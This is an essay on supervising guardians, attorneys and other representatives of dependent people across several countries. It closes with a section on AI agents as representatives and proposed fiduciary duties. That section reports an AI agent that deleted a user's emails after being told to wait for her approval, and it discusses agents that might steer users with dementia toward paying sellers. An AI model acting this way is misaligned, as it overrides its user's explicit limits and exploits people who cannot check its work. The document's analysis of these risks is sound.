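In Germany, a monitoring custodian supervises an attorney, a representative whom the dependent person chose. A court can appoint a custodian if the adult is too ill to hold the attorney to account and there are substantial signs that the attorney is ignoring their agreement or the adult's wishes. The civil code, in the text published by Landkreis Stendal, lets the court authorise the custodian to demand information from third parties as well, which could include a bank. Dethloff and Leven explain that since 2023 it has been possible to suspend the attorney's power if the adult or the adult's property is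 in serious and imminent danger, or if the attorney obstructs the custodian. Permanent revocation is a last resort.

In a Bavarian case published by Gesetze Bayern (2020), the local authority recommended a monitoring custodian for a woman whose son held her power of attorney. Within seven weeks, an expert had written a psychiatric report on her, the authority had concluded that the son was not meeting his duties, and the court had heard her. This was quick, but her son was present at the hearing. The English rules on visitors are better in this respect because they allow visitors to see the person alone.

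Supervising guardians work alongside the main guardian for longer. In Japan, the guardian needs the supervisor's consent for major transactions, such as borrowing money or selling land, and the dependent person can cancel a transaction made without it. The guardian's spouse, siblings, parents and children cannot serve as supervisor.

Under French law, if the guardian comes from one side of the dependent person's family, the judge should where possible choose the supervisor from the other side. The guardian must consult the supervisor before any serious step, and the supervisor must report misconduct to the judge. A relative from the other side may well watch the guardian more closely than a stranger would, but an old family quarrel may also affect that relative's judgment.

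A supervisor who must consent to a representative's decision can prevent a loss, but shares responsibility for any decision they approve. For example, a supervisor who agreed to the sale of a house has a reason to defend the price later. Reviewers who only report have no approval to defend, but they achieve little if the judge does not read their reports.

The British system for living organ donors avoids this difficulty by separating the two jobs. The independent assessor looks for signs of pressure or payment, and also interviews anyone who is consenting on the donor's behalf. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates transplants, then decides, and surgeons commit an offence if they go ahead without its approval. Assessors often work at the hospital, but outside the transplant team. In England, a court must also approve the donation if the donor is a child or an adult who lacks capacity.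 In a case like that of Jerry Strunk, whose mother wanted him to give a kidney to his brother, an assessor would have tried to talk to Jerry without her.

Financial supervision relies more on routine paperwork than supervision of medical decisions does. An operation has a date, so someone can insist on a check before it, but money can be lost gradually at any time.

### Inventories, accounts, bonds and blocked accounts

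Suppose a court makes a son the conservator for his mother, who has savings of 200,000. He first files an inventory of what she owns. During the first year she receives 30,000 in pensions and he spends 50,000 on her care, so his annual account should end with a balance of 180,000. If he has taken 20,000 for himself, a bank statement will show only 160,000.

A representative who has stolen money can hide the theft by inventing 20,000 of house repairs. His figures will then match the bank's, and a reviewer will discover that the repairs are false only by asking for receipts or visiting the house. If he never listed a second account, containing 30,000, in the inventory, he can empty it and no later report will show the loss.

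| Tool | What it can catch or repay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The later disappearance of a listed asset | Anything left off the list |
| Annual account with bank statements | False balances and unexplained withdrawals | Invented or inflated bills |
| Audit with receipts | Payments for work that nobody did | Poor care at a normal price |
| Visit | Neglect, isolation, a house in disrepair | Theft from accounts |
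| Blocked account | Large withdrawals, before they happen | Misuse of money for daily spending |
| Bond | Repays financial losses up to a limit | Larger losses, and harm other than lost money |

Since representatives write their own accounts, a court needs evidence from someone else. According to the National Center for State Courts, a Nebraska committee recommended in 2010 that guardians and conservators attach bank statements to every account and that auditors review them all. The committee also wanted to stop them from withdrawing cash without a judge's permission. A bank statement shows a cash withdrawal but not who spent the money. A committee in Arizona proposed random audits and unannounced visits, which a guardian cannot prepare for.

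Maine's annual report covers conflicts of interest as well as money. Guardians must disclose anything of more than trivial value that they, their household or their close relatives have received from someone who provides goods or services to the adult. They must also disclose business relationships with people they have paid. In Maine, a guardian who hired her husband's care company, as Angelique Friend did in California, would have to make these disclosures every year.

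A dishonest guardian can leave answers blank, but the adult and others entitled to notice receive a copy of the report within 14 days of filing and may know what was left out. Maine's court must review each report at least once a year. If the court formally approves a report after a hearing, it then presumes the report is accurate about anything the guardian adequately disclosed, so a relative who objects later has to prove otherwise. Guardianships that began before September 2019 without an order to file annual reports are exempt until the court issues one. The exemption covers some of the longest-running cases, in which guardians have had the most time to become careless.

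A bond is a company's promise to repay the dependent person, up to a fixed sum, if the representative's misconduct costs them money. The company can then claim the sum back from the representative. In one of GAO's cases, a lawyer in Washington, DC let her secretary handle the money of two elderly women. The secretary forged 34 cheques, worth more than $42,000, on one woman's account in a year. A court thought the lawyer would probably have noticed if she had read the bank statements. It ordered $97,000 in restitution, and by August 2010 bonding companies had paid all but $27,000.

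Court orders against the thieves often bring in much less. A Colorado accountant who had to repay over $2.5 million had paid $4,366 by June 2010. Many bonding companies also check an applicant's credit history, so a bond can keep out some risky guardians. But a bond could not return the house of one of the women in Washington, which the city had auctioned because the lawyer failed to pay the property taxes.

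The size of a bond can quickly go out of date. If a court sets it at $50,000 to match a woman's savings, and the conservator then sells her house for $400,000, the bond covers only a ninth of the cash. The Nebraska committee wanted courts to check the amount every year. GAO found that courts do not always verify that a guardian has a bond.

A blocked account prevents loss because the bank will not release the money without the court's permission. German custodians normally have to keep invested money in one, but a custodian who is the adult's parent, child, sibling or spouse is exempt. The exemption spares families some paperwork, and a blocked account would not stop a custodian who is also an heir from spending too little on the adult's care.

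German judges can check only whether such a custodian acts lawfully, according to a presentation published by MAGS NRW, a state social affairs ministry. A judge cannot order better care merely because it seems wiser. But custodians must by law follow the adult's wishes, so a son who keeps his mother in a cheap home against her wishes may be breaching his duty.

### The Associated Press review of 1987

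In 1987 the Associated Press published a year-long investigation in which 67 reporters and editors examined 2,200 randomly selected guardianship files from courts across the United States (Los Angeles Times, *Move Under Way to Reform Laws Covering Guardianship of Elderly*). *Guardian Accountability Then and Now* (Hurme and Wood, 2002) reports that 48% of the files were missing at least one annual account and only 16% contained a report on how the person was. Another 13% contained only the papers that opened the guardianship, so in about 290 cases the court had no record of what happened after it appointed the guardian.

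The reporters chose the files at random, so their figures are much better evidence of ordinary supervision than a collection of scandals would be. However, a missing account does not prove theft.

The investigation led the American Bar Association to hold a conference on guardianship in 1988, and many states tightened their rules in the following decade. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, supported volunteer monitoring programmes in 53 courts over seven years. Volunteers visited people under guardianship, checked accounts and searched records.

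Guardians often had little idea what courts expected of them. When Hurme and Wood surveyed practitioners in 2000, only five of 81 said that guardians could easily get a sample report or an explanation of how to complete one. Some of the gaps in the files may therefore have been the courts' fault, and giving guardians a page of instructions would have been a cheaper way to address those gaps than using an investigator.

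The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report*, based on a 2020 survey, found that courts had made progress, especially in using technology, but still needed more staff, better data, closer review of reports and regular visits. This evidence is weaker than the Associated Press review because it relies on what people said about their own courts. People from courts with better systems may have been more willing to respond, and judges and administrators described the courts as more active than respondents as a whole did.

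### Twenty proven cases and two fictitious guardians

GAO's 2010 investigation examined 20 closed cases from 15 states and the District of Columbia in which guardians stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts failed to oversee the guardian in 12 cases and to screen the guardian properly in six. Courts and federal agencies did not communicate effectively about an abusive guardian in 11 cases.

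GAO selected cases in which a court or other authority had already established wrongdoing, so they show how oversight fails but not how often it does. Losses averaged about $34,000 per victim but varied widely. A 101-year-old in Colorado lost $2 million, while the Alaskan company's 78 or more other clients lost less than $6,000 each on average.

Several courts had clear warnings of problems with a guardian or conservator. A Colorado conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years, and court examiners told the family that the examiners lacked both the time and the knowledge to deal with the case. In New York, a court renewed a lawyer's appointment as guardian of a retired judge six times in three years, although the lawyer had recently been bankrupt and was running up new debts. The lawyer misappropriated at least $327,000. A guardian in Washington State failed to visit one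 client for nearly eight months and received a disciplinary letter, but was still responsible for 86 adults when GAO published its report.

In the worst case, a Kansas social worker and his wife abused the residents of their unlicensed group home for almost two decades. He was one woman's guardian, conservator, therapist and landlord, and he also received her federal benefits. If other people had held these roles, they might have noticed the abuse. He never filed the accounts the law required. The authorities investigated only after children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm.

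GAO also tested how four states certified professional guardians. It invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, and one who used a dead person's Social Security number. Both obtained certificates in New York and North Carolina and met the certification requirements in Illinois and Nevada. They passed the exams in three of the states and attended a one-day course in New York. No one checked their credit or discovered that the number belonged to a dead person.

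The four states GAO tested may have been easier to fool than most, because GAO avoided states that took fingerprints or required several days of training. No court appointed either applicant to look after a real person, but officials in Illinois and Nevada said their local courts did not generally run background checks, so a judge might well have relied on the certificate. Passing an exam on guardianship law shows that a candidate knows the rules, but a dishonest candidate could learn them too.

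### Recent findings in Florida and England

In January 2025, state auditors published a report severely criticising the Florida office that regulates professional guardians. According to the Miami Herald's *Florida's elderly guardians operate with little oversight, 'shocking' state audit finds*, the office's routine oversight of private guardians consisted of an optional questionnaire. Guardians who filled it in gave details such as their number of clients, and swore that they did the job with reasonable skill. The office did not verify or analyse the answers, and one of the auditors told legislators that it was like letting pupils grade their own tests.

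During the 19 months the audit covered, the state had 566 registered professional guardians, and the office received 174 complaints about them. It disciplined 12 guardians, but its public website had inaccurate information about seven of them. The site showed only seven of 28 upheld complaints. One guardian had 15 upheld complaints, of which the site showed two, so a family looking up that guardian would not have learned about the other 13.

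The Florida Auditor General's *Office of Public and Professional Guardians and Selected Administrative Activities* (2020) had already found that the same office lacked policies required by state law. After the second audit, the department in charge promised a proper monitoring tool. Florida has built a guardianship database, but OPPAGA's *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025) found that its data were incomplete and that no unique identifier linked guardians to their cases. If a guardian neglects clients in three counties, each court may therefore mistake the neglect for an isolated error.

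County clerks do some of the routine monitoring of guardianships and assist the courts, which keep the power to decide, according to Florida Court Clerks & Comptrollers' *Guardianship Audits* (2021). But some conflicts of interest do not show up in a guardian's accounts. The Miami Herald reports that the Guardianship Program of Dade County sold a client's house to an investment company for $125,000 in 2015. Weeks later, the company resold it for $149,000 to the girlfriend of the programme's property coordinator. The coordinator had helped manage the first sale, and the couple ended up living in the house.

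The client's account would have shown that the house was sold for $125,000 and that no money was missing. Florida law, in the version published by FindLaw, requires an independent accountant to audit each public guardian's office at least every two years, but an accountant who checked only the books would have found nothing wrong. To detect the conflict, someone had to look up the later sale and know who the buyer was. The county's inspector general uncovered the conflicts after a series by the radio station WLRN.

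In England, the Office of the Public Guardian takes about nine months on average to complete an investigation, and losses can continue during that time. If an attorney is taking £500 a week, the dependent person loses almost another £20,000. The agency cannot suspend the attorney itself, but it can ask the Court of Protection to do so. Delay also harms honest attorneys, who may spend most of a year under suspicion because of a sibling's unfounded complaint.

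### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer should not owe the job to the person under review. Japan's ban on close relatives is a sensible minimum. English mental capacity advocates are in a more awkward position because the authority that wants to move someone into a care home also requests the advocate. The advocates work for separate organisations and can take a dispute to court, which reduces the problem. The Florida office has a different problem because it funds the public guardians it is supposed to investigate. If it closed a bad programme, it would have to find new guardians for all the programme's clients.

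New York courts appoint examiners to read guardians' accounts, and the dependent person usually pays for them. This gives examiners no reason to please the guardian, but it makes close scrutiny expensive for people with modest savings. A $500 fee that is trivial for an estate of $1 million is a serious loss for someone with $5,000. Public funding is fairer, but it exposes reviewers to budget cuts.

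Reviewers also need information that the representative cannot filter. Bank statements sent directly by the bank are much harder to falsify than copies from a guardian, and reviewers learn more from talking to the dependent person privately than with the guardian in the room. In the United States, courts lack useful information that federal agencies hold. The Social Security Administration appoints people to receive benefits for those who cannot manage them, and it has information on which of these appointees have misused the money.

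GAO's *Incapacitated Adults* (2011) recommended that the agency find a way to share such information with state courts. The agency refused, arguing that privacy law forbade it and that court-appointed guardians receive the benefits in only 1% of its cases. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. The privacy concern deserves some weight, but the law could allow a narrow exception for a judge who is about to give someone control of an adult's savings. The Department of Veterans Affairs already shares its information when a court in a guardianship case asks for it.

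Finally, someone, though not necessarily the reviewer, has to be able to act on what the reviewer finds. Even an independent visitor gives the dependent person very little protection if nobody acts on the visitor's report for months. The German arrangement seems the best of those described here, because a quick suspension protects the adult while the custodian investigates, and only a court can authorise permanent revocation.

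### What supervision costs

Good figures on the cost per case are hard to find. The Office of the Public Guardian has charged most deputies £320 a year for general supervision, and £35 where the estate is small, but these fees don't show what the work costs. In the United States, most of the courts in California, Florida and New York that answered a 2004 GAO survey said they lacked the money to oversee guardianships. *Incapacitated Adults* (Brown, 2011), GAO testimony to the Senate, suggested that courts might be reluctant to pay for better monitoring without evidence that it worked.

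GAO therefore recommended that the federal government consider pilot projects to measure the cost and effectiveness of different methods. GAO lists this recommendation as implemented because a federal agency widened a grant programme for legal services to include cooperation with courts on guardianship. The change may have been useful, but it did not test whether visits or audits prevent losses.

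Courts could start with random audits, which would be cheap. If a full audit costs 1,000, auditing one case in 20 each year costs an average of 50 per case, and a guardian who steals for ten years has about a 40% chance of being audited at least once. Auditing one case in ten raises the average cost to 100 and the chance to about 65%. A court could improve these odds by choosing cases in which accounts are late or the guardian has drawn complaints elsewhere, but it would need records that link each guardian to all their cases.

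## When the representative dies, falls ill or stops acting

Unlike a representative with a conflict of interest, a son who has a severe stroke while managing his mother's affairs cannot ask for a substitute or tell anyone what still needs doing. Everything he did for her stops, so the main danger is delay. A court that spends three months looking for the ideal replacement may do her more harm than one that appoints an adequate person within a week.

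Some help continues without a representative. Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, carers and doctors who reasonably believe that someone lacks capacity can provide care and treatment in that person's best interests, and can pay for it with money in the person's possession. The mother will still get her meals and medicine. But these rules do not let a care worker draw on the mother's bank account or sell her house, so her unpaid bills build up.

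Whether the son is still her representative in law depends on how he was appointed. If he is her attorney, his authority ends automatically when he loses capacity, in England and in states such as New Hampshire, whose General Court has adopted a uniform act on powers of attorney. A court-appointed guardian, however, may remain in office while unconscious. Under the American uniform guardianship act, reproduced in the Hawaii Legislature's bill *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), an appointment ends only on death, removal or a resignation that the court approves. English deputies also need a court order before they can stop acting, according to the government's guidance, *Deputies*. These rules prevent representatives from walking away, but they can also mean that someone who can no longer act is still named in the court's records.

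### Replacements, from the quickest to the last resort

| Replacement | Trigger | Proof | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-attorney who can act separately (England) | The other attorney dies, resigns or loses capacity | None, because the co-attorney already has the power | None |
| Successor guardian (US uniform act) | An event that the court has specified | The event has happened, and the successor has filed an acceptance | None |
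| Standing deputy (Germany) | The custodian cannot act for practical reasons, such as illness | No set form | As long as the obstacle lasts |
| Temporary substitute (US uniform act) | A removal case is pending, or the guardian is not performing effectively and the person needs immediate action | The pending case, or a court finding | Six months |
| Emergency guardian (US uniform act) | Substantial harm is likely and nobody else appears able and willing to act | A court finding | 60 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
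| Decision by the court or authority (England, Switzerland) | England: the adult lacks capacity for the matter. Switzerland: the deputy is unable to act | A finding by the court or authority | Usually a single matter |
| Public authority as custodian (Germany) | No individual or association can do the job adequately | A court finding | Until the court ends it |

A co-representative can take over fastest, but only if the two can act separately. In England, attorneys must act jointly unless the document appointing them provides otherwise. Joint attorneys have to agree on every decision, which makes it harder for one of them to steal. But if one dies or loses capacity, the other normally has to stop too, according to the government's guide *When a lasting power of attorney ends*. If each of two attorneys has a 5% chance of dying or losing capacity in a given year, and the risks are independent,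 a joint power has almost a 10% chance of failing that year. If they can act separately, the power fails only if both are lost, which has a 0.25% chance of happening.

Under German law, custodians with the same responsibilities must normally act together, but one can act alone if delay would be dangerous, according to the civil code text in Deinert's *Synopse BGB*.

The next option is a successor named in advance. In England, the person who gives a lasting power of attorney (the donor) can name a replacement who takes over if the attorney resigns, dies, loses capacity, goes bankrupt (for financial matters) or, in most cases, divorces the donor. Attorneys cannot choose their own successors. Temporary absence does not trigger the replacement. An attorney who spends two months in hospital with a broken hip still has capacity, so the replacement has no power unless the attorney gives up the role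 permanently.

Under the American uniform act, a court can appoint a successor guardian at any time, to take over when a particular event occurs. A successor conservator must also provide any bond the court requires. A seriously ill parent can nominate a standby guardian for their child. The court can appoint that person if it finds that, within two years, the child is likely to have no parent able or willing to care for them. The parent stays in charge until then.

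In Germany, a court can appoint a standing deputy (*Verhinderungsbetreuer*) as a precaution, to act whenever the custodian is temporarily unavailable in practice, for example because of illness or travel. An approved custodianship association can also be the standing deputy, which is useful because it can have several staff available. A standing deputy avoids the need to apply to the court for each absence, but a bank may reasonably wonder whether the custodian is really away.

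The American uniform act relies more on notice. Relatives and others whom the court has identified are entitled to know if a guardian will be unable to perform the role for more than a month. This works for a planned absence, such as a long trip, but not for a sudden illness, such as a stroke. A guardian who is going away can delegate some powers but not all, and a parent can delegate most powers over a child for up to nine months.

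### Temporary and emergency appointments

If nobody has arranged a replacement, a court has to find one quickly. The Maine Legislature's *Temporary substitute guardian or conservator*, which enacts the uniform act's rule, suspends the existing guardian's authority while the substitute serves, so a hospital does not receive competing instructions. The court must notify the dependent person and the guardian within five days of appointing the substitute.

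A court can appoint an emergency guardian for an adult whom nobody else appears able and willing to help. The Washington State Legislature's *Emergency guardian for adult* requires more proof than the uniform act. The court needs clear and convincing evidence that the appointment is likely to prevent substantial and irreparable harm, and that no less restrictive arrangement would meet the need. The adult and the adult's lawyer normally get at least 14 days' notice of the hearing. A court visitor tries to interview the adult and reports a week before the hearing. The judge can skip the notice only if the adult would suffer substantial harm before a hearing, and must then hold a hearing within five days of the appointment. The emergency guardian reports to the court within 45 days.

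Two weeks is a long time in an emergency, but the delay protects adults who have never been under guardianship from losing rights on a relative's word. The delay makes less sense when a guardian has died, because a court has already decided that the adult needs one. The uniform act allows a court to appoint a successor at any time, which seems to let a judge shorten the process by reviewing only the new candidate. In England, replacing a deputy requires a new application and the same process as the first appointment, according to the law firm Anthony Collins.

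Sometimes the court or authority can make the decision itself, as the Swiss adult protection authority can under article 403 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Civil Code*. Under the English act, the court should prefer making the decision itself to appointing a deputy, and any deputy's powers should be as limited in scope and duration as is reasonably practicable. Direct decisions by a court work well for a single matter, such as approving an operation, but a judge cannot take on ongoing tasks such as running someone's household.

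### Colorado's guardian of last resort

If no relative, friend or professional will serve, a public body may have to. Colorado legislators created the Office of Public Guardianship for this purpose in 2017, without state funding. They hoped it would raise $1.7 million in gifts, grants and donations, but it collected about $2,000 in its first two years. Court fees brought in about $800,000 a year from 2019, and the office started accepting referrals in 2020.

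Colorado Politics' *Colorado's troubled guardianship office pursues 'cultural reset'* reported in August 2026 that most of the office's guardians left within a year, some within months. They complained of a toxic working environment. The office's report for 2024 listed 11 guardians, seven of whom had left by 19 January 2025. Denver Health, the largest organisation sending clients to the office, stopped doing so. In 2022, Denver Health had told a state hearing that one guardian had physically confronted a client in hospital, and that the office had effectively abandoned another client, who died there.

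More than two dozen of the office's first 80 clients died within three years. Most clients were elderly and medically fragile, so this does not show that the office caused any deaths. But the office refused to release more than ages and limited details, so outsiders could not tell whether better guardians would have made a difference. In 2024, seven former guardians asked the governor for an audit. One told Colorado Politics that the governor's office sent a form letter and never followed up.

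High turnover is particularly harmful in a public guardian's office because many clients have nobody else who knows them. It can also be hard for a court to notice, because when an employee leaves an institution that holds the appointment, there is no legal vacancy and nothing prompts a judge to look for a replacement. German law handles this better by requiring an association or public authority acting as custodian to tell the court within two weeks which employee is responsible for the adult, and to do so again if that person changes.

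Colorado's office has had a new director since November 2025. The Guardianship Alliance, a private organisation, had been taking cases that the office could not handle reliably. The alliance's guardianship director says relations with the office are much better, but he is not fully independent, because the office's new director is also helping the alliance with state funding problems. The office has hired a "flex" guardian who can take cases anywhere in Colorado, including districts without their own guardian.

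Colorado's public guardian must expand to cover all 23 judicial districts by 2030, and under a 2026 law it will also act as emergency guardian for some criminal defendants whom courts have found permanently unfit for trial. The state should have stabilized the public guardian's staffing before adding these duties. The public guardian can step in when a family guardian fails, but if the public guardian itself could not act, Colorado had only a private charity's spare capacity to rely on.

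### How the failure comes to light

The best evidence on detection concerns the "payees" who manage other people's benefits from the US Social Security Administration (SSA). In the 2024 financial year, about 5.7 million payees managed benefits for 7.7 million people, just over half of them children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees*.

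Deaths are easy to detect but do not always lead to a replacement. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up on Deceased Representative Payees* (2019) estimated that SSA had sent $10.7 million to 846 payees after they died. In the 57 cases that auditors examined closely, SSA had recorded 82% of the deaths within a month, but 68% of the dead payees had not been replaced after more than a year. In one case, a funeral home reported the death within four days, and SSA then sent $45,897 over the next five years.

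These cases are rare in so large a programme, and the auditors found them by looking for records that still listed dead payees. A relative may have spent the money properly, but nobody had checked that relative, and the agency did not know whether the benefits were reaching the right person. The agency had the information it needed, but recording a death in one database did not reliably start the search for a new payee.

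Illness is much harder to detect. *Payments to Aged Representative Payees* (2018), by the same inspectors, used a random sample of 100 from 42,931 payees aged 85 or over. Thirteen had already stopped being payees, and 13 others could not be found or refused to take part. Of the remaining 74, 58 were capable of managing the money, and 16 were either incapable or no longer managed it. Eleven of the 16, or about 15% of the 74, had a mental or physical illness that prevented them from managing it.

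One payee was a 94-year-old woman with dementia who received benefits on her daughter's behalf. Another daughter had been managing the money for seven years, perhaps well, but had not told the agency. The inspectors referred 14 cases in which someone other than the payee was managing the money. The agency appointed a new payee in ten of them, judged the existing payee suitable in two and began paying the beneficiary directly in one, while in the remaining case the beneficiary had died.

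The agency relied on payees to report their own problems, and its annual form included no direct question about whether they were still doing the job. Telephoning them would be an extra check that takes little staff time. Calling all 42,931 payees once a year for half an hour each would take about 21,500 hours, the work of roughly 12 full-time employees. A helpful daughter might answer for her mother, so the caller should ask to speak to both the payee and the beneficiary.

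Social Security Administration (SSA) rules bar people who need a representative payee from acting as one for somebody else, according to the inspectors' report *Beneficiaries Serving as Representative Payees Who Have a Representative Payee* (2016). An earlier audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General estimated that about 1,730 people were in both positions at once. The agency could have identified them by comparing its own records, without anyone having to call.

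### A representative who denies losing capacity

Dementia usually develops gradually, and the person may not recognise it. A husband who holds his wife's lasting power of attorney might pay one bill twice and forget another, but insist he is fine. The English act ends his appointment on "the lack of capacity of the donee", meaning the attorney, but does not specify which decisions he must be unable to make. He might manage the weekly shopping long after he can no longer judge the sale of their house.

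If the couple's daughter is the replacement attorney, she has no power until her father's has ended. *MCA 2005 sch 1 pt 3* (Mental Health Law Online, 2005) requires the Public Guardian to cancel the registration of a power "on being satisfied" that an event such as the attorney's incapacity has revoked it. But it does not specify what evidence is needed, and the husband may refuse to see a doctor. The Court of Protection can declare whether he has capacity for a particular decision, but the daughter would have to take her father to court.

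Meanwhile, his mistakes may bind his wife. Under the New Hampshire statute, the end of an attorney's authority does not affect anyone who acts in good faith without actually knowing that it has ended. This protects the attorney as well as a buyer or bank. The rule is fair to a buyer, who can't be expected to test the seller's memory, but the dependent person may bear the loss if the attorney sells something for too little.

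The uniform guardianship act handles the problem better for court-appointed guardians. A judge can appoint a temporary substitute without a diagnosis if the guardian is not performing effectively and the dependent person needs immediate action. Unpaid bills and missed appointments leave records that can be checked without the guardian's cooperation, which a memory test would require. The dependent person or anyone interested in that person's welfare can file a grievance, which the court must normally review. A hostile brother could exaggerate one missed payment, so the judge should look for a pattern. Still, mistakenly suspending a guardian for a few weeks is easier to correct than the sale of a house by a guardian who should have been suspended.

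### When the person who gave the power loses capacity

Ordinary agency, in which an agent acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, has the opposite weakness. Meiklejohn explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the person giving the authority must be able to understand the agent's acts and approve or disapprove of them. The traditional view was that the agent should have no authority if the person lacked that ability.

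The 1958 edition of the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treated the principal's loss of capacity like death. According to *Diminished Client Capacity*, the principal's incapacity ended the agent's actual authority and any apparent authority on which outsiders might rely. The article *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* criticised the Restatement for ignoring early cases that protected people who had dealt with an agent without knowing of the incapacity.

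Under section 3.08 of the current edition, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's loss of capacity still ends the agent's authority, but only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. The same notice requirement protects anyone dealing with the agent.

For example, suppose a woman asks her nephew to pay her bills and then develops dementia. At first he may notice her confusion without knowing that it is permanent, so he keeps his authority even though she can no longer properly check what he does. He loses that authority when a doctor confirms that she will not recover, just as she comes to depend on him completely.

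Durable powers of attorney avoid the second half of this problem. Under section 3.08, a written document can let an agent's authority continue after the person who granted it loses capacity, or make it begin at that point. England initially allowed enduring powers, which continue after the donor loses capacity. The 2005 act introduced lasting powers, which can cover personal welfare as well as property. A lasting power has no effect until it is registered. An attorney can make welfare decisions only when the donor lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes so, and can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it.

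A durable power of attorney is meant to avoid the need for a court-appointed deputy, but it works only while an attorney is able to act. The donor must have capacity when signing, so a woman with advanced dementia cannot appoint a new attorney after her husband dies. If he was her only attorney and she named no replacement, her family will probably have to ask the court to appoint a deputy.

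## AI agents as representatives and the sources of their conflicts

An AI agent can now do much of the routine work that a son does for his mother under a power of attorney, such as ordering her groceries, rescheduling a doctor's appointment and managing her money. It runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that a chatbot returns text and waits, whereas an agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself. For example, an agent planning a user's trip can search booking sites, compare prices with what the user is usually willing to pay, and buy the tickets with a stored card.

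Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others have built AI agents into their browsers and apps. Some agents pause for approval before each action, while others finish the whole task alone, and the user cannot always choose which. An agent may ask for passwords, financial and health records, and past messages, which would give it about as much access as a guardian has.

### Children, people with dementia and busy adults

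A ten-year-old who uses an AI agent already has a legal representative, usually a parent, who can choose the agent and limit what it may buy. The parent remains responsible for the child's affairs, and the agent is closer to a hired helper than to a second guardian. But the parent may never see what the agent suggests to the child, and may be no better than the child at judging whether the agent favours certain shops.

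A woman with dementia may have set up her AI agent while she was well. Two years later it still orders and pays for things, but she can no longer tell whether the purchases make sense. If she has an attorney or deputy, that person could check the agent's work, but only if they know the agent exists. Genasci Smith and her co-authors warn that an agent with access to many accounts can infer a user's cognitive decline from data it gathered for other tasks. The woman's son might respond to signs of decline by watching her spending more closely, while a company that earns money from sellers could respond by showing her more offers.

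Capable adults have a different difficulty. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. Her instruction was clear, and she presumably understood the technology better than almost any other user, but she had no way to see and stop each step in time. Most users also cannot see the options an agent considered and rejected.

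Only the child and the woman with dementia resemble people under guardianship in law. The researcher can accept a conflict of interest, switch to another provider or sue. A notice that an agent earns commission might help her choose a different one, but it would mean little to a seven-year-old, and the woman with dementia might forget it within the hour. A rule that works for capable customers may therefore fail to protect dependent ones who use the same agent.

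### Who owes the duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty is of little use unless a court can enforce it against someone. Nobody can sue software, because it has no legal personality, and it has no assets from which to pay compensation. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents do not apply to software. Any legal duty therefore has to fall on a company.

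It is less clear how a company would come to owe a fiduciary duty. Ordinary agency depends on the principal's control over the agent, and a user can instruct the software but has no say in how the company trains or configures it. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that American judges are unlikely to find an agency relationship between the user and the company, and that Congress should create the duty by statute. They would place it on both the developer, which trains the underlying model, and the deployer, which offers the agent to users. The duty would apply only while the AI agent was using authority that the user had delegated. They take this limit from a 1974 pensions law, under which a company is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They would start with health care and finance.

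Their proposed duty has at least four parts. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, get informed consent to use a customer's data for anything except the task, and get approval before certain high-stakes actions. They also could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. The brief argues that disclosure fails when customers lack the time or skill to evaluate it. Yet three of the four parts depend on a user who can understand a disclosure or give consent, so only the ban on steering would work for the woman with dementia without somebody's help.

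The objection about control is also weaker than it first appears. A guardian owes loyalty to a dependent person without being under that person's control, as does a trustee to a child beneficiary. Control is a feature of agency, which is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. Guardianship is the closer comparison for users who cannot supervise anyone, because it imposes a duty of loyalty when the person owed that duty cannot exercise control.

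In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that courts can start recognizing fiduciary duties for AI systems without new legislation, because common-law judges have long decided from the facts whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary. Under Marks's approach, courts would consider how a company markets a system, how the system is designed and presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. If a system behaves like a trusted adviser, its own words can create the duty, but the deployer is responsible for it. The duty of loyalty would prohibit self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting a user's emotional reliance, and a company could not avoid it through standard terms of service.

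Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reaches a similar result through the concept of an undertaking. Someone becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, openly or by implication, to act in another person's interest, if that person reasonably relies on it. Lange argues that developers give this undertaking through design, by building assistants that seem attentive and concerned for the user. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant is meant for companionship or sensitive advice, invites personal disclosures, or is used for a long time. The resulting duty would normally cover a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information, but it may not cover a tool used for a single session.

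Both theories suit dependent people in one respect, because the duty arises from reliance rather than from a contract they might be unable to understand. But a test based on how a system presents itself could miss the agents with the most power over money, since an agent that renews insurance and pays bills in the background may never claim to care about anyone. A company could also avoid the duty by making its agent sound colder while keeping the commissions. For agents that can spend money, a statute tied to delegated power, as the Stanford brief proposes, seems safer. The presentation test is more useful for companions and advisers, which can influence a user without access to a bank account.

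Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers the objection that an AI system is only a tool, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. He replies that a hammer does not give personal advice on every part of someone's life, and that the companies could carry the duty of loyalty instead. The second reply largely answers the point about personhood, because lawmakers can regulate the business that profits from an AI agent without deciding what the agent is.

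Responsibility is harder to deal with when it is divided, as when one company trains the model and another builds a shopping agent on it. Lange proposes that duties follow control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, whoever monitors and updates the system owes care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties. The principle is fair, but a customer who has overpaid would have to find out which company was responsible, and each could blame the other. It would be simpler to let the customer claim from the company that offered the agent, which could then recover its loss from the trainer. Lange leaves open who owes the duties when people run a freely available model on their own computer.

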